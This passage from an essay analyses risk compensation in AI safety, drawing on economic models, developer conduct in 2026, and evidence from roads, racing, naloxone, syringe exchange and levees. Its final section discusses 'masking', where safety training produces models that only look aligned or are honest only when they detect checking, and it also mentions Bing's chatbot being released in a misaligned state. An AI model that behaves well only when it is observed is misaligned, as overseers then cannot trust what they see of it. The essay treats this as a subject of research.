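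He represents this limit as a ceiling on C. With k still at 1, a ceiling of 3 has the following effect:

| Safety work (S) | C with no ceiling | Survival with no ceiling | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

The developer reaches the ceiling at S = 4. Beyond that point it cannot respond to safety work by raising C, so the offset is zero and survival recovers. Trammell expects this U-shaped pattern to be typical.

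How much a developer compensates therefore depends on how much it is holding back because of safety. A commenter on the essay called this "meaningful restraint" and doubted that AI developers were showing any. Without restraint, safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell agreed there was little restraint at the time. But he thought there was a good chance of more once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks, and risk compensation would then become stronger.

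The ceiling is also likely to rise, because better chips and algorithms increase the level of capability that developers could reach if safety were no concern. If the ceiling in the table were 9 instead of 3, survival at S = 10 would be 41 percent instead of 74 percent. Aviation had decades to improve safety while the gains from reckless flying stayed small. AI safety would have to improve faster than the ceiling, which is rising quickly.

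### Developers that misjudge the risk

Overconfidence makes the outcome much worse. Suppose S is 4 but the developer believes it is 8. With no ceiling, it chooses C = 7, expecting a 42 percent chance of survival, but the real chance is 17 percent. Correcting its belief would raise the chance to 47 percent without any new safety work. But if the developer kept overestimating safety by a factor of two, more safety work would slowly lower the chance of survival towards 14 percent.

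Exaggerating the benefit of each further improvement is even worse. Suppose the developer believes that effective safety is the square of S. Raising S from 2 to 4 then leads it to raise C from 3 to 15, which cuts its chance of survival from 22 percent to about 2 percent.

Joe Collman, who writes about AI safety, thinks AI is especially prone to this kind of error. People are used to technologies whose builders understand them, and they carry that assumption over to AI systems that nobody understands well. Researchers may then fix the faults they know about while others remain, so that perceived risk falls much further than actual risk. The responses that worry him go well beyond building more capable systems:

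- People stop pushing for stronger safety measures or international coordination.
- Developers advance capabilities faster.
- They trust systems in situations unlike those they have tested.
- They rely too much on alignment research done with the help of AI systems.
- They spend too little on more principled alignment research.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with Collman about how much this matters. He regards several of these responses as opportunity costs, and thinks lower perceived risk does little to cause them. He would expect the world to advance capabilities at nearly the same pace if all work on building safe AI stopped. He also pointed out that safety workers in other fields mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced absolute risk.

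Collman accepted the point about other fields, but considers AI different because a single failure could be unrecoverable, leaving no chance to correct the estimate. He does not expect the most reckless developers to respond to warnings. He is concerned about well-informed, fairly careful people who are slightly overconfident, and who would make the important decisions if governments restrained everyone else. Shah's argument seems stronger for the present race, and Collman's seems stronger if the race is partly brought under control.

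Visible danger also provides some protection. Carlsmith points out that users avoid technology they know to be unsafe. A system that often fails in obvious ways will have fewer users and less access to important work. If a partial mitigation removes these failures but leaves rarer and more serious ones, people may use the system where it can do more damage.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that Microsoft may have done the world some good by releasing its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, in a blatantly misaligned state. The episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. Microsoft could apparently have improved the chatbot by training it on human ratings, but the same training might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved chatbot could have given false reassurance about them.

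They identify three sources of false security. Decision-makers may think a particular system is more aligned than it is. Society may see a technique work on current systems and conclude that AI risk in general is low. Developers may also do "safety-washing", work meant more to look safe than to reduce risk. They recommend mostly information remedies, such as having outside auditors assess high-risk systems and saying clearly when a technique may fail on more capable systems. They also want developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a deployment. The focus on information fits the arithmetic above, in which correcting an overconfident belief did more good than extra safety work.

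### When other people bear the loss

The developer in Trammell's model counts the whole catastrophe as its own loss, whereas a real company would bear only part of it. Guest and colleagues describe the result as a "dangerous valley". A developer won't deploy a very unsafe system because doing so would be bad even for itself, and a very safe system is good for everyone. In between, a system can be safe enough for deployment to benefit the developer but too dangerous for it to benefit society. An alignment effort that moves a very unsafe system into this middle range, and no further, leaves society worse off.

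Trammell's formulas can show how wide the valley might be. Suppose society values life without the system at 3 (an invented number), while the developer still values it at 1, and both gain C if the system works. At S = 2 the developer goes ahead, and society's expected utility falls from 3 to 2.4. At S = 4 it is 2.8, and it does not return to 3 until S is about 4.5. By this measure, safety work that raises S from 1 to any point below about 4.5 does net harm.

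The valley lies between the point where the developer wants to proceed and the point where society would want it to. Guest and colleagues propose licensing as one way to avoid it, which would let a regulator block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts. In this example, the regulator would refuse a licence until S reached 4.5. The regulator would have to know S, and if it overestimated S, it could allow deployment while S was still in the valley. The same problem can arise before release, because a capable system may be dangerous during training or limited use.

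Markets and courts make developers bear some of the cost of the harm they cause. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that use AI bear safety-related costs, so an AI provider can charge them more for a safer product. In this model, competition among those businesses generally increases safety investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are "judgment-proof" (too poor to pay the damages a court might award).

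These pressures should narrow the valley for ordinary accidents. They are much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a disaster cost a thousand times what a company was worth, the company would leave almost all of the loss out of its calculations, even if it could pay for every smaller accident.

### What competition adds

Competition can strengthen or weaken risk compensation. If rivals already force every developer to move as fast as possible, a safety measure can't make them move faster. But if a small lead is very valuable and only fear of disaster holds developers back, they have a strong reason to respond to any safety gain by moving faster.

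*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between two AI firms, each choosing a speed between a pause and a full race. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it.

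In the model, each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the step before, and may add less. Firms already far above the threshold may therefore see little extra danger in continuing, which helps to explain why they would race when the danger is greatest.

Safety research could have opposite effects on these firms, depending on how far above the threshold they are. If they are waiting just above it, raising the threshold lets them start moving again, which is ordinary risk compensation. If they are racing far above it, a large enough rise could bring them back into the range where they would both pause. This second effect, which cannot occur in Trammell's model, is a reason to value safety work even in a race. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the two-firm analysis as showing that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high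 risk rules it out. A safeguard that made disasters less likely without raising the threshold could therefore help keep a race going. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

Some advocates of regulation argued in 2026 that safety research could put the most reckless developer in the lead if following its recommendations is optional. Their argument has four premises. More capable developers progress faster, because they attract investment and can use their own systems for research. Higher safety standards slow a developer down. Reckless developers are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt more of the standards that safety researchers recommend than reckless ones do. If these premises hold, strong research combined with weak regulation would slow cautious developers and let reckless ones pull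 ahead.

Even a small difference in speed could matter if progress builds on itself. Suppose one developer's capability doubles every six months and another's every seven. After three and a half years, the first has doubled seven times and the second six, so the first is twice as capable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to keep choosing it after both had chosen it. If companies behave the same way, a safety measure that slows one developer could make it less careful later. However, the participants were not running AI companies, and they came mainly from South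 Africa and Poland.

The argument's weakest premise seems to be that higher standards always slow a developer down. Developers had a commercial reason to adopt training on human ratings, for example. The argument applies mainly to measures that take time or reduce revenue and do little for customers, such as long tests before internal use.

Helping cautious developers keep up would not necessarily make the race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies to competing developers and finds that helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often lower overall safety. Under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will not compromise as much on safety to keep up. If one developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, helping it can be better. The effect of a cautious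 developer falling behind therefore depends on how much more cautious it is than its rivals and how they respond.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects voluntary standards to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and compete to match responsible practices. For example, he says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that a particular practice led them to choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This contradicts the uneven-adoption argument, at least for practices that help a company recruit.

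But Amodei also says that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Anthropic's policy shows that voluntary restraint has limits. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that in 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. Anthropic now promises safeguards and published safety evaluations instead. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong mitigations, the world could become less safe. This is close to the uneven-adoption argument, which describes cautious developers like Anthropic.

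Investors do not always punish caution, at least in the short term. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced a delay in training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence about how investors would treat a company that lost its place at the frontier.

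### Regulation that covers only one party

Regulation, the usual response to uneven adoption, can lower safety if it is weak and applies to the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

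Invented numbers can illustrate their simplest version, in which revenue depends only on safety. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, which the parties split equally, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each party adds 0.5, so final safety is 1 and each makes a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver final safety of at least 0.8. The developer can stop contributing to safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.8. The developer's profit rises to 0.8, while the specialist's falls to 0.16, which is still enough to keep it in business. The rule backfires because it requires less safety than the market was already providing and lets the developer contribute nothing.

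Regulating both parties can avoid this. Suppose the developer must provide at least 0.6 and the specialist must bring the total to at least 1.2. Final safety is then 1.2, and each party makes 0.84, more than it made without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more in safety, and the law commits them both to doing so.

Laufer and colleagues find that the rule can backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety without it and the specialist still makes a profit. This is a reason for caution about laws that regulate only particular uses of AI. It does not extend to all weak regulation, because in their numerical example a rule for the general-purpose developer alone slightly improved safety.

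The developer in this model responds by cutting its safety work. Trammell distinguishes this from risk compensation, in which a developer increases capability, and he leaves safety cuts out of his main model. A real developer could do both, which would make the total offset larger than his formulas suggest.

### How developers behaved in 2026

Anthropic's release decisions provide some of the clearest evidence that safety work can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly without safeguards. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

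In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Better filters therefore allow Anthropic to release stronger models.

Public statements from August show the same link between safeguards and speed. OpenAI slowed down and introduced new safety practices after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities seemed to be outpacing safety and alignment. Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI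 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These cases show more restraint than Trammell saw in 2024. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has also said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Safety is probably not the only reason for such decisions. Companies also have to consider governments, customers and investors, and Anthropic became a public company in November. But if a company goes ahead with a release because its safeguards have improved, its response is the same whether it was worried about the harm itself or about being blamed for it.

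None of this shows that the offset is above 100 percent. A developer can respond to a better filter by releasing a stronger model and still reduce total risk. To measure the offset, researchers would have to know what the developer would have released without the filter, and how dangerous each model would have been. If the developer would have released nothing, the filter has added some risk to the public in exchange for the model's benefits. If a rival would soon have released a similar model without a filter, the comparison is much more favourable to the filter.

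A better misuse filter may fully offset the added misuse risk of a stronger model, but it does not reduce any added risk from the model's own aims. Guest and colleagues mention a similar case, in which decision-makers see that an alignment effort has addressed some of a system's risks but do not realise that others remain. Leaving one kind of risk unaddressed seems the most plausible way for a good safeguard to raise total risk, because it can happen even when the developer correctly judges how well the filter works.

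A filter also influences training much less than release. A developer can train a stronger model and let its employees use it before the developer has a filter good enough for the public. Anthropic does limit this to some extent. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

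Amodei has suggested two ways for governments to slow AI development. One is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The other is to block the training and deployment of new models until developers have built matching safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

In Trammell's model, a limit on computing power caps capability (C), so once developers reach the cap, further safety work reduces risk. A safeguard requirement instead lets C rise with safety (S). If the rule requires a 99 percent chance of survival, C can be about 1 percent of S, so doubling S doubles the permitted capability while the risk stays at 1 percent. Developers offset every further safety gain in full, but at a level of risk the regulator has chosen.

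A strict requirement also reduces the harm from overconfidence. If the regulator and the developer both believe that S is 8 when it is really 4, the chance of survival under the 99 percent rule falls only to 98 percent. Without the rule, the same mistake reduces it from 47 percent to 17 percent.

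## Evidence on risk compensation from roads, drug use and floodplains

Nobody has measured how much AI developers offset their own safety gains by taking more risk. But researchers have spent fifty years trying to measure the same response in other people, mainly drivers, and most estimates put the offset well below 100 percent. The offset seems to be larger where people have a lot to gain from extra risk or do not bear the losses themselves.

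To calculate an offset, researchers have to know what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour. A chapter on drivers from Science Serving Society uses this as its baseline. Suppose engineers expect a better guardrail to prevent 10 percent of deaths among drivers who hit it, but it prevents only 7 percent. Researchers would calculate an offset of 30 percent. But if the engineers were too optimistic, and the guardrail would have prevented only 7 percent even if drivers hadn't changed their behaviour, there was no offset.

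### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features. Peltzman's 1975 paper, *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, used trends in deaths over time and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, an offset of about 100 percent. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took less care.

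This method's weakness is that it relies on a forecast of how many people would have died without the rules. Peltzman based his forecast on economic and other variables, and a modest error in it could create or hide the whole effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among car occupants.

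Later work mostly contradicted Peltzman. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for each vehicle's type and age. It linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

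Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, returned to trends over time, as Peltzman had used. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Even this kind of evidence, then, does not reliably show a full offset.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belts allow a better test because US states made wearing them compulsory at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combined the dates of these laws with yearly data on belt use and deaths in each state from 1983 to 1997.

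They looked separately at people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so it can affect pedestrian deaths only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, deaths in this group should rise as belt use rises.

In the raw data, states with higher seat belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, and some earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of risk compensation. But the cause could run the other way, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav dealt with this by comparing each state with itself over time and using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a law that let police fine only drivers they had stopped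 for something else.

With this correction, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no statistically significant effect on people outside cars. A smaller dataset of accident counts, from 17 states over six years, showed the same result.

The study provides stronger evidence against a full offset of this kind than against a partial one. In one version of the model, the best estimate is an increase in deaths outside cars equal to about 13 percent of the lives saved inside them. The 95 percent margin of error runs from a small decrease in deaths outside cars to an increase that offsets roughly 40 percent of the lives saved. In the other version, the best estimate is a slight decrease in deaths outside cars.

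The federal government expected to save 5,536 lives a year by raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent, but Cohen and Einav's estimates imply 1,500 to 3,000, which is 46 to 73 percent fewer. The accident data show no sign that drivers took more risks that mainly endangered people in their own cars, such as speeding on empty roads. That kind of risk compensation could explain some of the shortfall without showing up in pedestrian deaths. Another possible explanation is that state surveys exaggerated how much the laws raised belt use. The surveys generally observed drivers in daylight in the middle of the week, and people who buckle up only because of the law may do so less often at night.

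*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the original results and extended the data to 2019. It found that the stricter kind of law reduced the death rate among car occupants by 5 to 9 percent, and its main models again showed no effect on people outside cars. However, when states with larger populations were given more weight, three of four models showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter one. Seat belts therefore probably saved many lives, and they may have made some drivers a little less careful.

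Insurance appears to change driving more than seat belts do. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory or limited drivers' liability for accidents. They found that insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurance covers much of the financial cost of a crash but doesn't protect the driver from injury.

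### Racing drivers

Driver behaviour is hard to study on ordinary roads because weather, traffic, alcohol and enforcement all vary. Stock car racing has much less of this variation. Russell Sobel, an economist who studied the American racing series NASCAR with Todd Nesbit, told Insurance Journal (2007) that they could in effect observe the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

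Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) describes Sobel and Nesbit's results for races from 1972 to 1993. A 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, but injuries still fell. Sobel and Nesbit also followed five long-serving drivers to check that the result did not come from changes in who was racing. These drivers had more accidents as their cars got safer.

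These figures imply a fairly small offset. If 10 percent safer means a 10 percent lower chance of injury in each accident, and 2 percent more reckless driving means 2 percent more accidents, then injuries fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10 percent. The more reckless driving therefore offsets about 18 percent of the reduction in injuries.

A later study by Andrew Maness, based on 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013, found a stronger response. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports that a 10 percent improvement in safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8 percent. By the same arithmetic, the offset is up to about 34 percent. The safety measures in this period included head and neck restraints, energy-absorbing walls and a redesigned car. Maness estimated that together they led to 3.6 percent more wrecked vehicles.

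Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major safety rule that required racing drivers to wear head-and-neck restraints. They found that the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers but led to more accidents per race (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics*, 2023). It also increased the danger to spectators and pit crews, who were not wearing the restraints. A study that counted only injured drivers would have missed this added danger. Because Pope and Tollison studied a single rule, other changes in the sport at about the same time could have contributed to the result.

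The largest estimate from racing is a full offset in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in an accident than to safety changes in general.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that racing drivers might compensate more than ordinary ones because driving slightly faster can greatly improve their chance of winning, whereas an ordinary driver gains little from it. Competition probably adds to this, because a racing driver who stays cautious will lose places if a new restraint makes the others bolder. On an ordinary road, other people's speeding gives a driver no more reason to speed.

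### Naloxone and the risk of overdose

The drug naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it quickly enough. By mid-2017, every US state had made it easier to obtain, for example by letting pharmacies supply it under a standing order instead of individual prescriptions. Some politicians worried that drug users would take more opioids if they knew somebody nearby could revive them.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) tested this in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* by comparing cities before and after their states changed the law. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15 percent, opioid-related thefts by 30 percent, and arrests for possessing opioids by 17 percent. Deaths did not change on average, although they rose by 14 percent in the Midwest. Since naloxone makes each overdose less likely to kill, no change in deaths would imply that something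 had cancelled the whole benefit.

The explanation may be something other than risk compensation. A person who survives an overdose may go on using opioids as before, and may later overdose again, steal to pay for drugs or need emergency treatment. Doleac and Mukherjee say they cannot separate this effect from riskier use. An emergency room visit can also mean success if the patient would otherwise have died before reaching hospital.

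Other researchers disagree about the effect on deaths. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) used national death records from 1999 to 2014 and found 9 to 11 percent fewer opioid-related deaths after states adopted naloxone access laws, and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee respond that their own data are more precise, because they are monthly and local and include 2015, and that their analysis accounts for more of the other opioid laws states were passing.

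The timing makes both results less certain. Most states passed their naloxone laws in 2014 or later, as fentanyl, a very potent opioid, was reaching different regions at different times. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* also found more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids after naloxone laws. But it found the same after laws that tightened control of prescriptions, and suggests that users had switched to illegal drugs.

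Alexeev (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He argues that some of the original study's dates for the laws are wrong, that nobody can verify where its Google search data came from and that its statistical tests are invalid. When he corrected these problems, he found that naloxone access did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. He told Filter, in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, that 15 states were missing hospital data for some periods and that the figures for 10 states did not match the original study. Filter is sympathetic to harm reduction, but the data problems it describes are specific enough for other researchers to check.

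Alexeev's result weakens the evidence for risk compensation but doesn't show that the laws reduced deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee softened their own conclusion in the final version of their paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). They write that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little to reduce deaths without other measures.

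Studies of individual drug users find no sign of risk compensation. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2022) reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants who had received naloxone to take home. None of the five studies that measured heroin use found an increase. Of the four that measured overdoses, three found no change and one found fewer emergency visits. Only two of the seven were quasi-experimental, and people who join a naloxone programme may be more careful than those who do not.

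Connections' *Injection drug use frequency before and after take-home naloxone training* (2023) looked for subtler changes in a group of people who inject drugs, some of whom had learned to use naloxone. The researchers checked how often participants injected, how often they took benzodiazepines, which make an opioid overdose more dangerous, and how much of the time they used drugs alone. They found no evidence of an increase in risk.

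Naloxone might not encourage risk, because its effects are unpleasant. It reverses an overdose by blocking the effect of the opioid, which can put a dependent user into withdrawal. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* notes that people who use opioids strongly dislike this. A person who takes a larger dose because naloxone is at hand can expect to lose the high and feel very ill if it is used.

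Doleac and Mukherjee found that deaths increased more after the laws in places with fewer drug treatment facilities or more limited public health insurance. If this result holds up, even if their others don't, keeping people alive does more good where they can also get treatment for addiction.

### Syringe exchange and entry into treatment

Syringe exchange is a useful comparison because it is a partial measure, separate from the deeper remedy of addiction treatment. An exchange gives people who inject drugs sterile syringes in return for used ones, which reduces the spread of HIV but does not directly treat addiction. Treatment, for example with methadone, aims to reduce or end drug use. If partial measures delay deeper remedies, people who use an exchange should be less likely to enter treatment.

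*Assessing the Efficacy of Needle Exchange Programs* describes how an exchange could either increase or reduce drug use. It might encourage drug use by seeming to condone it or by making injection easier, or it might help people into treatment. The mere presence of this safety measure might even make the danger feel greater, by convincing people that the HIV epidemic is serious.

Hagan, McGough and colleagues (2000), in *Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment*, studied people who injected drugs in Seattle. They recorded who had used a needle exchange before the study began and who used one during the following 12 months, then compared these groups' changes in drug use and enrolment in methadone treatment. According to Drug Policy Facts, new users of the exchange were five times more likely to enter treatment than people who had never used it. Exchange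 use was also associated with staying in treatment longer and injecting less often.

This is the opposite of what the delay argument predicts, but it does not prove that the exchange caused people to enter treatment, because they chose for themselves whether to visit it. Someone who starts visiting an exchange may already be worried about their health, and the same worry could lead them to a clinic. The researchers adjusted their estimates for some differences between the groups but could not fully adjust for motivation. Motivation would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain all of a fivefold difference.

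Strathdee, Macalino and Vlahov (1999) followed 1,490 people who injected drugs in Baltimore between 1994 and 1998, a period in which the city opened a needle exchange. About a quarter entered detoxification. Among those without HIV, people who had been admitted to hospital had four times the odds of entering detoxification, even after the researchers allowed for recent drug use. Contact with health services in general may therefore lead people towards treatment, and an exchange provides regular contact to people who might otherwise have none.

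The evidence that needle exchanges do not increase drug use is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. Relias Media's *Needle exchanges do not boost drug use, study says* cites this 2003 trial on exchanges and how often people inject. Random assignment addresses the problem of motivation because people do not choose their own group. But a trial of injection frequency cannot show whether exchanges bring people into treatment.

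On balance, syringe exchange seems more likely to help people get addiction treatment than to keep them from it. This depends on treatment being available, since an exchange can refer someone to a methadone clinic only if there is one with room.

### Levees and the cost of rare floods

A levee can increase flood damage even if nobody behind it becomes careless. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White argued that the United States relied too heavily on levees and dams. By stopping the frequent small floods, these structures made low-lying land more attractive to build on. When a flood overwhelmed them, it destroyed far more property than it would have before. Geographers now call this the levee effect.

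A levee can reduce average losses while making the worst flood more destructive. In a hypothetical district of 100 houses, a river floods once every ten years and destroys every house, so the average loss is 10 houses a year. A new levee then stops every flood except one that comes once a century, which reduces the average loss to 1 house a year. If the levee attracts builders and the district grows to 400 houses, the average loss rises to 4 a year, offsetting 33 percent of the levee's benefit. The levee still looks worthwhile on average losses, but the flood that overwhelms it destroys 400 houses instead of 100. The offset reaches 100 percent only if the district grows to 1,000 houses.

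This has the same structure as the climber argument, but society can usually survive even a very large flood, so it makes sense to judge a levee by average losses as well as by the worst case. The new houses also benefit the people who live in them.

Residents may have little opportunity to learn how great the risk is. A flood that comes once a century on average has only a 26 percent chance of happening in any 30-year period. Most people who own a house behind the levee for 30 years will never see it fail, so the land will seem safe to them.

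Builders may also expect other people to cover their losses. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used floodplains as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Even if it would be better for nobody to build on a floodplain, people know that once enough houses are there, the government will protect them with levees. This makes a promise not to build levees hard to believe, so people build houses there before any levee exists.

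It is hard to measure how much development a levee causes. Governments tend to protect places that already have many residents or are growing quickly, so rapid growth behind a levee may have happened anyway. A convincing estimate would have to compare protected land with similar unprotected land and follow both for decades, because towns grow slowly.

White wanted planners to consider levees alongside other responses, such as land-use controls, flood warnings and insurance. Land-use controls can prevent the offset. If a town limits the number of houses behind a levee to 100, it keeps the whole reduction in risk. A ceiling on capability works the same way in Trammell's model.

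### When people compensate most

People can respond only to changes in risk that they notice. Building Speed gives an example from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Drivers had good reason to feel less safe, and car insurance claims fell by 40 percent. Claims returned to normal after six weeks, and deaths did within two years. Drivers responded strongly while the danger was obvious, and less as they got used to the change.

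A gain in safety is often harder to notice than a new danger. Trammell points out that drivers may take a long time to learn that their cars are safer, for example by seeing fewer friends injured. A study that ends soon after a safety rule takes effect could therefore miss much of the change in how people drive. Racing drivers may also respond slowly. By 2015, only eight of NASCAR's roughly 43 full-time drivers had raced when drivers in its top series were still being killed. If memories of those deaths kept drivers careful, recklessness could rise long after the cars were last improved.

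Risk compensation seems to depend more on the reward for taking extra risk than on whether people notice the safety measure. Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt, but any resulting increase in risky driving among ordinary drivers is small or undetectable. Racing drivers, who can win by taking risks, respond more clearly to safety measures. People with access to naloxone gain almost nothing from using more opioids, and the studies that follow individual users find no risk compensation.

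The offset is also harder to limit when other people suffer the losses. Insurance seems to have made drivers less careful by moving the cost of accidents to others, and racing restraints put pit crews and spectators at greater risk. Doleac and Mukherjee cite a study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, which found that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. Some of that increase probably came from patients feeling well again, but most of the added danger fell on their partners.

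These patterns come from comparing a few very different fields, so they are weaker evidence than the individual studies. No experiment has varied the reward for risk while keeping everything else the same. Racing drivers may also be unusually willing to take risks to begin with, so they could respond differently even if the rewards were equal.

AI developers meet all of these conditions. They know exactly which safeguards they have, they can gain a great deal by releasing a stronger model before their rivals, and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on other people. They are therefore more like racing teams or floodplain builders than ordinary drivers, and a substantial offset would not be surprising. But its size can't be estimated from these comparisons. The road studies cover thousands of deaths a year, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers and nobody has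 observed the catastrophe that matters most. Drivers also choose their own speed, whereas a developer's staff, investors and regulators can all influence a release. The encouraging evidence from syringe exchange is limited too, because the Seattle exchange sent people towards methadone treatment that already existed, and researchers have yet to find a fundamental solution to alignment.

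## Whether training away bad behaviour hides misalignment

Safety training may hide misalignment instead of removing it, which is called masking. A developer may then release a more dangerous model even without taking extra risks. Masking is mainly a concern about training, because misuse filters and isolated networks don't change the model. Training does, and it may change the evidence about the model's aims more than the aims themselves.

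### The masking argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards behaviour that overseers can see and judge.
2. Several different aims can produce the same visible behaviour.
3. A change that moves a fault out of sight can earn the same reward as a change that removes it.

If these are true, removing visible faults may select for models that only look aligned.

Experimental evidence supports the second premise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the examples of good behaviour in the alignment training did not alone determine which values a model learned.

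The premises show that training can mask misalignment, but not how often it does. That depends on which change is easier for a model to learn. If developers train against dishonesty in thousands of varied situations, becoming generally honest may be simpler than learning to tell when somebody is checking. If they train against it in only one kind of situation, the model can satisfy the training by becoming honest only in that kind of situation.

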